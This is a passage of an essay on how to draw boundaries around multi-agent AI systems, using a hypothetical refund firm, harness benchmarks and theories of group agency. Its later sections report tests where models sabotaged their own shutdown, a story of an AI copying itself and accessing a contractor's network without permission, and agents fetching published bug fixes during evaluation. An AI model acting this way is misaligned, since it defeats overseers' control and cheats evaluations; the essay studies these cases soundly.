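Both of Simon's features are present. Over one step, the planner barely affects the others. If it had started at 20 days instead of 10, their readings would have changed by only a tenth of a day. Over time, the planner responds to the other three, but only to their average, so which worker started at 30 makes no difference to it. Organisation theorists might call the planner loosely coupled to the rest.

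The weights also show where to draw the boundary. The two workers alone make a poor unit, because each gives the other a weight of 0.33 and gives the checker and planner a combined 0.34. If the unit includes the checker, each member gives the other two a combined weight of 0.66 and the planner only 0.01. The boundary also depends on the period being explained. Someone explaining what happens within a few steps can treat the workers and the checker as one thing and the planner as part of its surroundings. After 100 steps, all four agents have nearly the same reading, and an explanation of why they agree has to include the planner.

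If the notes file is removed and the workers and the checker have no other way to learn one another's readings, each gives a weight of 0.99 to its own reading and 0.01 to the planner's. The average of the three still approaches the planner's reading as before, but the differences among them shrink by only 1% a step and take about 69 steps to halve. After 17 steps, the first worker's reading is 27.2 days, the second worker's and the checker's are 14.5, and the planner's is 13.8. The second worker is much closer to the planner than to the first worker, so the three no longer form a group. Any remaining influence between the workers passes through the planner.

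In the firm itself, the group would partly survive, because a worker can learn from each rejected draft how the checker reads the rule. The nightly wipe also does less than removing the file, because the agents can still share notes during the day.

Real agents don't take averages. A worker that finds a note may adopt it completely or ignore it, and the weights could change from one request to the next. Engineers could estimate the weights by altering one agent's reading and seeing how much the others' readings change. Measures from information theory are meant to estimate integration from the records.

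### A hundred copies of one model

The philosopher William Wimsatt approached the matter from the other end, by asking when a whole is a mere aggregate of its parts. In *Aggregativity* (1997), he gives four conditions. A property of a whole is aggregative if:

1. it stays the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones;
2. adding or removing parts changes only its amount;
3. it stays the same when one splits the whole into groups of parts and puts them back together; and
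4. the parts don't help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

Suppose 100 firms each use one copy of the same model to process a similar pile of refund requests, and the copies share no memory and exchange no messages. The copies are a mere aggregate with respect to their total number of wrong refunds, averaged over many runs. Swapping two copies leaves this total unchanged, and adding 50 copies raises it by half. Dividing the 100 copies into four groups of 25 and adding up the groups' totals gives the same number. The fourth condition also holds because no copy affects another.

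Each copy would still meet the second condition of mutual manipulability, because changing one copy's decisions changes the total. So 100 copies can all contribute to a total without forming a causally unified group.

The refund group at the original firm meets Wimsatt's conditions much less well. Swapping the jobs of the checker and a worker would probably change the total. Cutting the checker off from the notes does change it, even though every agent is still present. Together, that change and the nightly wipe prevent far fewer wrong payments than the sum of what each prevents alone, which is hard to explain if the agents contribute independently.

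Whether a group of agents is a mere aggregate depends on the property being explained. If the vendor charges a flat fee for each agent, the firm's bill is the sum of those fees however closely the agents work together, so the agents are an aggregate with respect to the bill. The same agents can still form a unit for explaining errors.

Lomax, in *What's in a System?*, would disagree with part of this. He argues that a firm or other collective can be a unit of analysis but can always, in principle, be decomposed into its members, because a reporting line or a norm works only through information that particular people hold. Likewise, one could say the notes file affects payments only through the agents that read it. That seems correct, but it doesn't make the refund group an aggregate in Wimsatt's sense, because explaining what the checker did still requires knowing what a worker wrote. Causal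 unity requires the parts to depend on one another, but it doesn't require the group to have any power beyond theirs.

The 100 copies may still behave very much alike. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vendor's latest update makes the model misread a rule, and that all the copies receive the same version. Each copy then gets a certain kind of refund wrong 90% of the time if the model misreads the rule, and 10% of the time otherwise. Before anyone has looked, the chance that the second copy gets the next such refund wrong is 50%. If we learn that the first copy got one wrong, that rises to 82%:

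(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.82

But if an engineer makes the first copy give a wrong answer, the second copy's chance of answering wrongly stays at 50%. The copies are alike because of a common cause, their shared weights, not because either affects the other. Once we know which version they are running, we learn nothing more about the second copy's answer from the first's.

Likeness of this kind can do a lot of damage. If each copy dealt with one such refund and the copies erred independently half the time, the number of wrong refunds would usually fall between 40 and 60. With a shared version, it will be close to either 90 or 10. The right unit for explaining 90 wrong refunds is the model, since changing its weights would change all the copies at once. Calling the copies a group adds nothing, because there are no links within the group to cite. (Whether copies might count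 as one agent for some other reason, such as a shared persona, is a separate matter.)

The two workers in the original firm share a model and a notes file, and either could make them behave alike. To separate the two effects, the engineers could run one worker on a different model and keep the shared file, then restore the model and give each worker its own file. The existing replays suggest that interaction matters more. The checker applied the same misreading as the workers even though it runs on a different model, and cutting it off from the notes prevented far more wrong payments than giving the workers another model did. However, the model swap can't rule out a tendency that the models share.

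### Short-lived and overlapping groups

Some groups exist only briefly. Suppose the workers and the checker share their notes for one hour in a 40-hour week, with the weights from the averaging example, and otherwise hear only from the planner. Averaged over the week, the weight one worker puts on the other is 0.33 ÷ 40, or about 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 it puts on the planner all week. Someone looking only at the weekly average would therefore miss the group, even though its members influenced each other strongly during that hour.

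A group that lasts only an hour can still be a mechanism. Craver and colleagues point out that many mechanisms don't coincide with any lasting object, and give erosion on a riverbank as an example. The members must have had time to affect one another and, through that, the outcome. In the averaging example, one step was enough to bring three agents into agreement. The hour-long group can explain a payment made during that hour. But if the group broke up on Monday and the error happened on Friday, something must have carried the misreading forward, such as a file or an agent's memory, and the explanation has to include it.

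Groups can also share members. Suppose, leaving out the planner, that the checker serves a team of two warranty workers as well as the two refund workers. The checker puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and on each of the four workers, and each worker divides its weight equally among itself, its teammate and the checker. Each pair of workers forms a tighter unit with the checker than without it. But the checker depends equally on both teams, so any method that assigns each agent to exactly one group has to break the tie arbitrarily.

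The outcome being explained can often settle which group the checker belongs to. The checker helps produce both wrong refunds and wrong warranty decisions, so it can belong to both groups. The groups are harder to separate when an error spreads from one to the other. If both refund workers read the return period as 30 days and everyone else reads it as 15, the checker's reading moves to 21 days after one step, and the warranty workers' reading moves to 17 after two. An explanation of why the warranty workers changed their reading has to cover both teams, even though the teams never exchanged a message.

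## Well-defined inputs and outputs

To explain what a unit does, an investigator must know which parts depend on one another and be able to state what goes into the unit and what comes out. Asking why the refund agents made 40 wrong payments and not 5 means asking what those payments depend on. Without a list of possible inputs, there is no function to explain and no experiment to repeat. If an engineer reruns the week with one change and gets a different total, they can't tell whether the change was responsible or whether some unlisted input also differed.

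A function, in the mathematical sense used here, always gives the same output for the same input. Agents don't meet that standard, so the weaker requirement for them is that the same input should always give the same probability of each output.

### Components and interfaces

The philosopher John Haugeland asked what makes a boundary more than arbitrary in *Mind embodied and embedded*, an essay that applies ideas from systems analysis to the mind, the body and the world. Aizawa, in *Haugeland on Systems*, gives his definitions of 1998, which run roughly as follows:

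- An interface is a point of contact between components where the relevant interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple".
- A component is a relatively self-contained part of a system. It interacts with other components only through interfaces, and it contains no interfaces at the same level.
- A system is a relatively self-contained whole made of components that interact at interfaces.

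Each definition relies on the others, so one can't identify the components first and look for interfaces afterwards. One has to study the interactions and draw the boundary where they are narrow and simple, which may not be where a boundary is easiest to see. In the excerpts collected in *from Having Thought* (2008), Haugeland warns that the body's surface seems a more important interface than it is because it is visible. He also says that if the details of the sand constantly steer an ant crossing a beach, understanding the ant's path requires treating ant and beach as one unit. Each refund worker has a visible boundary too, because it runs as a separate program, but the notes file may steer it as closely as the sand steers the ant.

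Clark, in *Reinventing Ourselves*, agrees that we should look at interactions but denies that an interface has to be narrow. Computers on a very fast network exchange enormous amounts of data, but we still count them as separate machines because we can disconnect one at a well-defined point and connect another. This seems right for agents. A worker agent may read a hundred pages of notes before each decision, but the engineers can log every word and replace the worker with another that reads the same file. A narrow channel is still easier to study, because finding which line in a hundred pages mattered could take many replays.

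Aizawa objects that anatomists speak of the muscular system, although an eye muscle and a calf muscle have no interface with each other. A common function and way of working seem to unite the muscles. Marcin Miłkowski replied in the discussion below the post that two mobile phones of the same kind also share a function and a way of working, but they aren't a system. On Aizawa's broader usage, 100 unconnected copies of one model might count as a system, but calling them one wouldn't help anyone trace how one part affected another.

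### One request, two answers

Suppose we treat the two workers and the checker as one unit, which takes a request as input and either pays or denies it. The notes file is outside the unit. Every day, some customers ask for $80 back for opened headphones, which the policy doesn't allow. On Monday the notes are clean, and the unit pays such a request 5% of the time. That evening a worker writes its misreading in the file, and on Tuesday the unit pays the same request 90% of the time. The request alone therefore doesn't determine the unit's decision, or even the probability that it pays.

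A reader of the logs could easily miss this. If the requests arrive evenly over five working days, the box pays 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 90% = 73% of them. That average is correct for the week, but the chance of payment on any given day is either 5% or 90%.

One repair is to count the notes file as an input. The workers also write to the file, so it has to appear among the outputs as well. If r is the request, n the notes before it, d the decision and n′ the notes afterwards, then:

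(d, n′) = F(r, n)

Describing the box by its inputs and outputs explains a single refund well. The box refunded the headphones because it usually gives a refund when it receives that request with that note. This description is less useful for explaining the week's refund total, because it takes the note as given, and much of what needs explaining is how the note got there.

Another fix is to put the file inside the box and treat it as internal state. The equation stays the same, but the notes are no longer an input. Given the notes on Monday morning, the probability of every later decision depends only on the sequence of requests. The answer to the tenth request may depend on the previous nine, which is how one misreading could affect a whole week. This fix works only if nobody outside the box writes to the file. If a manager posts a ruling there on Wednesday, the ruling is another input.

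The engineers could also widen the box to include the manager, the planner and eventually the whole firm. That removes some unlisted channels but adds others, since the manager gets emails and phone calls. A very wide box also explains little, because "requests in, refunds out" describes the firm correctly whether or not its agents share a file.

For "why 40 and not 5?", internal state seems the best choice, because it covers both where the note came from and how it spread without bringing in the rest of the firm. If the nightly wipe means every day starts from the same empty file, and the agents keep no other memory overnight, a day's decisions depend only on that day's requests, so the engineers can replay Thursday without first replaying Monday.

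### Causal abstraction

Every box leaves something out, and causal abstraction is a way of checking whether it leaves out too much. A coarse description is faithful to a detailed one if intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. Let τ be the rule that turns a detailed state into a coarse one, i a change to the detailed system, and j the coarse counterpart of that change. For every i that matters to the question, we need:

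τ(result of i in the detailed system) = result of j in the coarse description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the same theory for single networks. One of their conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property is that researchers could insert the pattern into the network and predictably make it misrepresent its input as having that property.

The original box fails the test. Its coarse description is "pays 73% of headphones requests". If the engineers wipe the file and then summarise, the box pays 5% of those requests. If they summarise first, the description contains no file to wipe, so the figure stays at 73%.

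Suppose the summary also records whether the file contains the misreading. Wiping the file changes this from yes to no, and both routes give 5%. Rewording the note passes too, as long as the agents treat both wordings alike. But if somebody adds a correction further down the file, the box pays 40% of the time with both notes present. The summary is the same as before because the file still contains the misreading, so it can't predict both 40% and 90%. It would have to record the correction as well.

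To pass, a description only has to reflect the effects of changes that are relevant to the question. For example, an account of how the notes affect decisions doesn't have to reflect the effects of changes in the payment tool.

In the earlier averaging example, m, the average of the workers' and the checker's readings of the return period, is an exactly faithful summary because the planner responds only to m. Raising one worker's reading by 3 days has the same effect on the planner as raising m by 1 day. This remains true after the engineers remove the notes file, even though the three agents then no longer form a group, so a faithful summary is not evidence of causal unity.

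The file affects whether m also describes each agent. With the file, all three readings soon equal m, but without it they differ for much longer.

### Models and systems

The model has the most clearly defined inputs and outputs of all the candidate units. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). With its weights fixed, it is a function in the strict sense, but people investigating the refunds want to explain a different function.

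Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model from a language-model system, which is software that uses a model as part of its flow of control. Even adding a rule for choosing the next token turns a model into a system, and they write that "only systems behave". Mechanistic interpretability explains why a model assigns the probabilities it does. A system's behaviour may also depend on tools, repeated calls and other models, and the more complex the relationship between the model and that behaviour, the less of it a model-level explanation covers.

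They give the example of a feature that is only a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system. The checker's model might have a feature for "the notes cover this case", but studying the model's weights wouldn't reveal what the notes contained. They expect multi-agent systems to be especially hard to explain in this way, but they support this with comparisons to flocks and markets rather than experiments. They think a causal, mechanistic study of whole systems is feasible, and that interpretability researchers settled on models for historical reasons.

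Explaining a system's behaviour requires a list of what to specify besides the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h, which consists of three procedures that select what the model sees, carry out its actions and update the state, and determine when to stop. Zhu and Cai's configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), adds the environment and whoever delegates authority. Zhu and Cai leave out people whom the system affects but who neither run it nor delegate to it, such as a customer wrongly refused a refund. These people's complaints can still come back as inputs, which an engineer listing the channels might overlook.

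Regulators need the distinction too, because laws such as the EU AI Act place different duties on providers of models and on providers and deployers of systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary unclear. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, defines a model as a "representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". It describes an AI system as an engineered system that contains a model and uses it to produce predictions. Sun and colleagues point out that a modern language model makes decisions and isn't obviously a representation of anything. The OECD, whose definitions influenced many of the others, described models as representations in 2022 and as core components of systems in 2024.

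They propose defining a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This makes the notes file and the checker's permissions part of the system rather than the model, which seems correct. But both a single worker in its harness and the whole refund deployment fit the definition of a system, so the definition doesn't determine which of them to use as the unit of analysis.

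The distinction between a model and the system built around it could matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components outside the model had elicited the material.

### Changing only the harness

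If the harness belongs in the unit, changing it while keeping the model and the tasks should sometimes change the results. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both at the same settings of reasoning effort, including these:

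| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The switch adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored in the Standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness, so it can't show how much each contributed.

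OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely reason for such gaps. In July, the benchmark's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results support the same conclusion. The harness settings, like the refund firm's choice about its notes, determined which earlier outputs came back as inputs.

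The choice of harness doesn't always matter this much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points. The direction of the larger differences depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, but with another, on the hardest tasks, it led one of them by 14.

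The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 may come from what the harnesses preserve. A coding agent's work stays in the files it edits, so the agent can recover much of its progress by rereading them, whereas a player that loses its reasoning about a game may have to start over. Neither experiment tested this directly.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. It cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness were only 4.9 points apart. But Liu and Han cite a study of a related benchmark in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points, so some of these gaps may be noise.

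The variation in scores, B, across models M and harnesses H splits into three parts:

Var(B) = variation between models + variation between harnesses + interaction

The interaction is the part that depends on which model runs in which harness. Liu and Han's exceptions are examples of this, so how much a harness contributes can only be stated for a particular model. The model and harness together are usually a better unit for explaining a score than either alone.

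### Loops, shared files and the open web

In an agent, most outputs return as inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe this loop using a state that includes the conversation and any lasting memory. At each step, the harness selects part of the state to show the model, the model produces an action, and the harness combines the old state, the action and the environment's response into a new state.

The apparent circularity disappears if every step has its own variables. The note written on Monday affects Tuesday's drafts, and those drafts affect Tuesday's notes, but no variable affects itself. The engineers can then intervene at one step and follow the effects forward. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that recovery from errors is a property of the harness and not of the model. That seems wrong, because the harness can return an error message that the model fails to use sensibly.

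Shared files are harder to handle when someone outside the box also writes to them. Suppose a warranty team outside the box writes to the notes file. The engineers can record that team's entries and insert them at the same times in each replay. This works if the team would have written the same entries whatever the refund workers wrote. But if the team was responding to the refund workers' notes, a replay with different refund notes would still contain the team's old responses, and would describe a week that couldn't have happened. The box then has to include the warranty team.

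When an agent has open web access, an investigator can't list in advance everything it might read. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair in 71% of trials. An investigator who didn't know this would have mistaken a copied fix for one the model had written. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off all network access except to the model.

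The refund firm could do the same if its agents don't need the web. If they do, it could save the pages they read and serve the saved copies in replays, but an agent in a changed replay might request a page that the firm hadn't saved.

Even the connection to the model can introduce unlisted changes. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) evaluated one unchanged harness ten times in August and September 2026. Every recorded setting matched, but the study couldn't rule out hidden changes by the model's provider.

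### When the boundary leaks

A unit without a clean interface can still be explained, though the explanation will cover less. To explain one refund, the engineers need to know what the worker read, not everything it could have read. If the trace includes a web page with the wrong return period, they can repeat that step with and without the page. The result would explain this refund, but they couldn't use it to predict what the worker will do when it finds a different page.

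For a more general explanation, the engineers need to know how much unlisted inputs affect the output. They can hold every listed input fixed, rerun the week on several dates, and compare the averages. Suppose these ranged from 35 to 45 wrong payments. The engineers could still attribute the drop from 40 to 5 to the nightly wipe, because this variation is much too small to explain it. But it could explain the drop from 40 to 36 when they gave the workers another model.

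## What counts as a single agent

So far, we have counted the refund firm's two workers and its checker as three agents because each runs as a separate program with its own context. That is convenient for replays, but there are other ways to count. Two workers on the same model might be one agent running twice, and a worker that the firm restarts every morning might be the same agent all week or a new one each day. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such cases, mostly to work out which AI systems have minds or which ones the law should sanction. An engineer explaining a failure would consider many of the same candidates for what counts as one agent.

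### Weights, instances, personas and memories

The simplest candidate is the model's weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for rejecting it. A model is an abstract function, which exists even if no computer runs it. Unlike a running instance, it doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

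The running instance seems more promising, but the term is ambiguous. The hardware can change during a conversation, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas. One chip may also serve several conversations at once. Recent writers therefore tend to favour the virtual instance, or something close to it. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The refund firm's agent instances are virtual instances with a harness around them.

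A persona is a character that a model adopts. *The Pando Problem* (2025) points out that the same weights behave differently if the prompt announces a conversation with a wise fairy-tale squirrel instead of a helpful assistant. A persona can also recur across many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives it a broadly malicious persona in unrelated contexts. If 100 unconnected copies of a model all became hostile to customers, their shared weights would be the common cause, but citing the persona would identify more precisely what about the weights mattered.

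In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses the instance with its memory. He thinks we talk to virtual entities bound to a conversation's memory thread. If the provider switches the conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model, the thread continues with the new model.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, denies that any of these candidates lasts from one step to the next. He compares the character in a chatbot to Frodo Baggins and holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps. In *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, Beckmann and Butlin quote this comparison and reply that a model stores internal results for every token it has processed and uses them to produce the next one. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what follows token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

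This reply matters less for explaining behaviour than one might expect from the numbers, because another copy of the same model could recompute the stored results from the same transcript. A different model couldn't, because it would have to process the text with its own weights, as the refund checker does when it reads a worker's note.

### Counting by beliefs and desires

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, a principle it calls psychological individuation. The paper traces this approach to John Locke and quotes a version in which mental states belong to the same thinker if and only if they tend to interact with one another, and with no other mental states, in the way that mental states do. This resembles causal unity, applied to beliefs and goals instead of parts. The paper doesn't claim that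 AI systems are conscious. For its purposes, it is enough that something behaves as if it were pursuing goals.

The main case is a story set in 2030. A man asks Claude to speed up his home internet, and Claude creates seventeen copies of itself. The copies work with agents from other companies, and the connection improves. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Are the Claudes one agent, or eighteen including the original?

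Arbel and colleagues use twins, Anna and Betty, to show that the number of agents depends on what each twin wants. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied whenever either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the blame while Betty carries on. Deterring them then requires punishing both, as if they were one agent. By the same reasoning, the eighteen Claudes are one agent if each only aims for the connection to improve, but separate agents if each aims to be the one that improves it.

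The evidence about how current models treat their copies is weak. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research of whether models would sabotage their own shutdown. Models that already sabotaged shutdown did so more when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. However, the warning also drew attention to the shutdown, and that alone might have increased sabotage.

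The principle is also hard to apply, as they admit. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Someone can also copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation, and it is unclear which of the resulting agents is the original. Gradual replacement raises a similar problem. If an agent gets new weights, then a new prompt, then a new context, psychological continuity doesn't settle when it stops being the same agent.

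We can often explain behaviour without deciding which copy of an agent is the original or whether an agent survives gradual replacement. Suppose a worker misreads the refund rule on Monday, and on Tuesday the firm makes four copies of it. If the firm copies the whole conversation, the copies inherit the misreading, and Monday's mistake helps to explain the errors of all five workers, whichever is the original. If the firm copies only the weights and the prompt, the four new workers start without the misreading. Likewise, after a gradual replacement, the engineers need to know whether the misreading remains, and they can find out without deciding whether the worker is still the same agent.

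### One instance with two roles, two models with one memory

Suppose the firm asks a single instance to argue the customer's case, then to argue against it, and then to decide. The two roles have opposed goals, so counting by goals gives two agents. But everything the instance writes in one role is in its context when it takes up the other, so Locke's condition suggests that there is only one. Both roles also serve the goal of reaching a correct decision, so they form one coherent bundle if we look at the whole task. The principle is incomplete because it doesn't specify the level at which goals have to be coherent.

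The instance is probably the better unit for explaining a wrong decision here. If one instance invents a receipt while arguing for the customer and then accepts it while arguing for the firm, the error has spread within one context. The engineers could test this by giving each role its own instance, with only the customer's original request shared between them.

When two models take turns in one conversation, Chalmers counts one individual because the thread continues. Beckmann and Butlin favour counting one for each model because they give more weight to the links within a model than to the transcript. Counting by beliefs and desires gives one agent if each model takes over the goals of the one before it.

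| Way of counting | One instance argues both sides | Two models take turns in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 2 |
| Virtual instance | 1 | 2 |
| Persona | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on whether a persona can move between models |
| Memory thread | 1 | 1 |
| Beliefs and desires | 1 or 2, depending on the level | 1, if the goals carry over |

In other systems, several agents share one memory but have different instructions. *The Pando Problem* describes subagents that share a context and leave notes for later instances. The refund firm's workers and checker share only a notes file, but it led them all to treat opened goods in the same wrong way. Their goals still differ, because the workers are supposed to draft decisions and the checker to catch bad ones. Under the principle, they would therefore probably be separate agents with a shared belief. But the group and its notes file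 together explain why there were 40 wrong payments and not 5.

### When a group is an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known account of how a group can itself be an agent, in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent, they say, needs:

1. states that represent how things are;
2. states that specify how things are to be; and
3. the capacity to process both, and to act when the world doesn't match what it is aiming for.

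A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group and is reasonably rational. Being rational includes not holding contradictory judgements, which majority voting can make difficult.

Suppose the refund firm replaces its checker with a panel of three agents. The policy is to pay if the request arrived in time and the goods are unopened, and to refuse otherwise.

| | In time? | Unopened? | Pay? |
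|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent with the policy, but the majority's aren't. The panel votes that the request meets both conditions, yet votes not to pay. List and Pettit proved that this problem, called the discursive dilemma, extends beyond majority rule. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgements, gives all members equal weight, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

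One solution is to vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from the results. The panel then pays, although two of its three members would have refused. List and Pettit think such cases give group agents a certain autonomy, because the group's judgement on a question can differ from what most members think.

The choice of procedure also affects how often the panel decides correctly. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. (Copies of one model would probably make more of the same mistakes.) An agent then gets both conditions right for 64% of valid requests, so a panel that votes on the decision pays about 70% of them. A panel that votes on the conditions pays about 80%. The dilemma arises on the 10% of valid requests that make up the difference. But voting on the conditions also leads the panel to wrongly pay slightly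 more of the requests that arrive in time but with opened goods, about 9% against 7%.

A pipeline that ends in a majority vote seems to fail the third condition for agency, at least as a group. Once the vote is over, the pipeline does nothing if the payment turns out to be wrong, and nothing makes Tuesday's votes consistent with Monday's. If the panel votes only on whether to pay, it can't contradict itself about a single request, because it gives only one answer. Someone could even say that the pipeline represents some refunds as valid and aims to pay those.

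The panel would have a better claim to being a single agent if it kept a record of its judgements, compared each new vote with them, and reopened the question whenever they conflicted. List and Pettit describe a procedure much like this for human groups. AI agents could follow it too, if an engineer built it in or the agents adopted it themselves.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He wants the theory to use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to represent something like goals and beliefs, and to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of the smaller ones. He says active inference,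 which expresses nearly everything as beliefs, has some of these features.

Until there is such a theory, his test for a higher-level agent is whether it helps to model the collective as an agent with beliefs and goals. He doesn't think this fully explains what separates a real superagent from a mere collection.

A comment under Kulveit's post offers a toy model. An agent's choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and the outcome is the resulting pair. If both flip, each choice can be intentional, since either agent might believe that the other's action depends on its own. But the pair's joint choice can't be. Whatever value u we assign to each outcome, flipping both coins is worth

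(u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)) ÷ 4

and an average can't exceed the largest of its terms. So at least one definite pair of choices is always as good as flipping. If both agents simply choose heads, the joint choice can be intentional, because a preference for HH makes it the best.

The comment calls the model extremely simplistic, and the model certainly counts too much as collective intention. Under the model, two agents that have never interacted would have a collective intention whenever both chose heads, since we can always invent a preference for that result. The model tests whether we could interpret the pair's behaviour as intended, but not whether anything connects the two agents.

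### A unit to hold liable

Arbel and colleagues propose an approach to liability that avoids counting agents directly. They distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which identifies the AI agent itself as an entity with stable, coherent goals. They want the law to use both, because even a careful human may be unable to foresee or monitor everything an agent does.

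An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed legal entity that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager holds the A-corp's master key and can give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Any action taken under a valid credential legally counts as the A-corp's, and the A-corp can't escape liability by blaming a subagent. The owners normally risk only their stake, but courts could hold them liable for more if they commit fraud or leave the A-corp with too little money.

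This arrangement is supposed to produce thick identity. Since AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, a manager should share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers choose badly will lose their resources and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like agents with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think registration will eventually have to be compulsory, partly because accident victims can't choose which AI they deal with.

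The incentives may well improve precautions, but selection only works after an A-corp has done damage. Coherent goals also wouldn't have prevented the errors in the refund week, because a misreading could spread even if everyone agreed on the aim of paying valid refunds.

A-corps can survive the replacement of every AI inside them. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. Their system ties an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key and a responsible human. It treats an undeclared change of model as tampering, because someone could otherwise substitute a malicious model under a trusted name. Both rules suit their purposes, which suggests that even the law may need more than one rule for whether an agent remains the same after its AI is replaced.

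### Agents and explanations

A system can be a good unit of explanation without being much of an agent. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) says that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and that it adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. The refund queue does poorly by this standard. If the return period changed and nobody updated the agents' instructions, the queue would probably keep applying the old rule. But a mechanism doesn't need goals, so the queue can still be the mechanism that turned one misreading into 40 wrong payments.

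A legal person can also be a poor unit for causal explanation. Suppose one A-corp handles refunds, another handles warranties, and their agents share a notes file. An error could start in one A-corp and cause wrong payments in the other. Neither A-corp contains the whole mechanism, and each may contain uninvolved agents, such as one that schedules deliveries. Signed credentials would show which A-corp authorised each payment, but an investigator would still have to trace the error through the notes file.

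Official definitions can confuse agency with the number of agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, for reserving "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents. The paper argues that a single system that uses tools and pursues goals autonomously already qualifies. That seems right, since one worker with access to the payment tool could send a wrong refund on its own. If a rule based on the regulator's description counted instances, a firm could also easily avoid it by moving two agents' roles into one instance with the same permissions.

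## Whether the human supervisor belongs inside the unit

However we count the agents, we still have to decide where to put the people who oversee them, and the best choice depends on the question we are asking. We can treat the refund firm's supervisor as a source of inputs from outside the unit, as a part of the unit, or as part of a larger control structure in which the firm oversees the supervisor and the supervisor oversees the agents.

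### The supervisor as an input

The simplest choice is to leave the supervisor outside the unit. The agents send out draft refunds above $500 and get back approvals or rejections. This works well for explaining why there were 40 wrong payments and not 5, because we don't need to know how the supervisor decides. The week would have ended with between 30 and 42 wrong payments whatever the decisions were.

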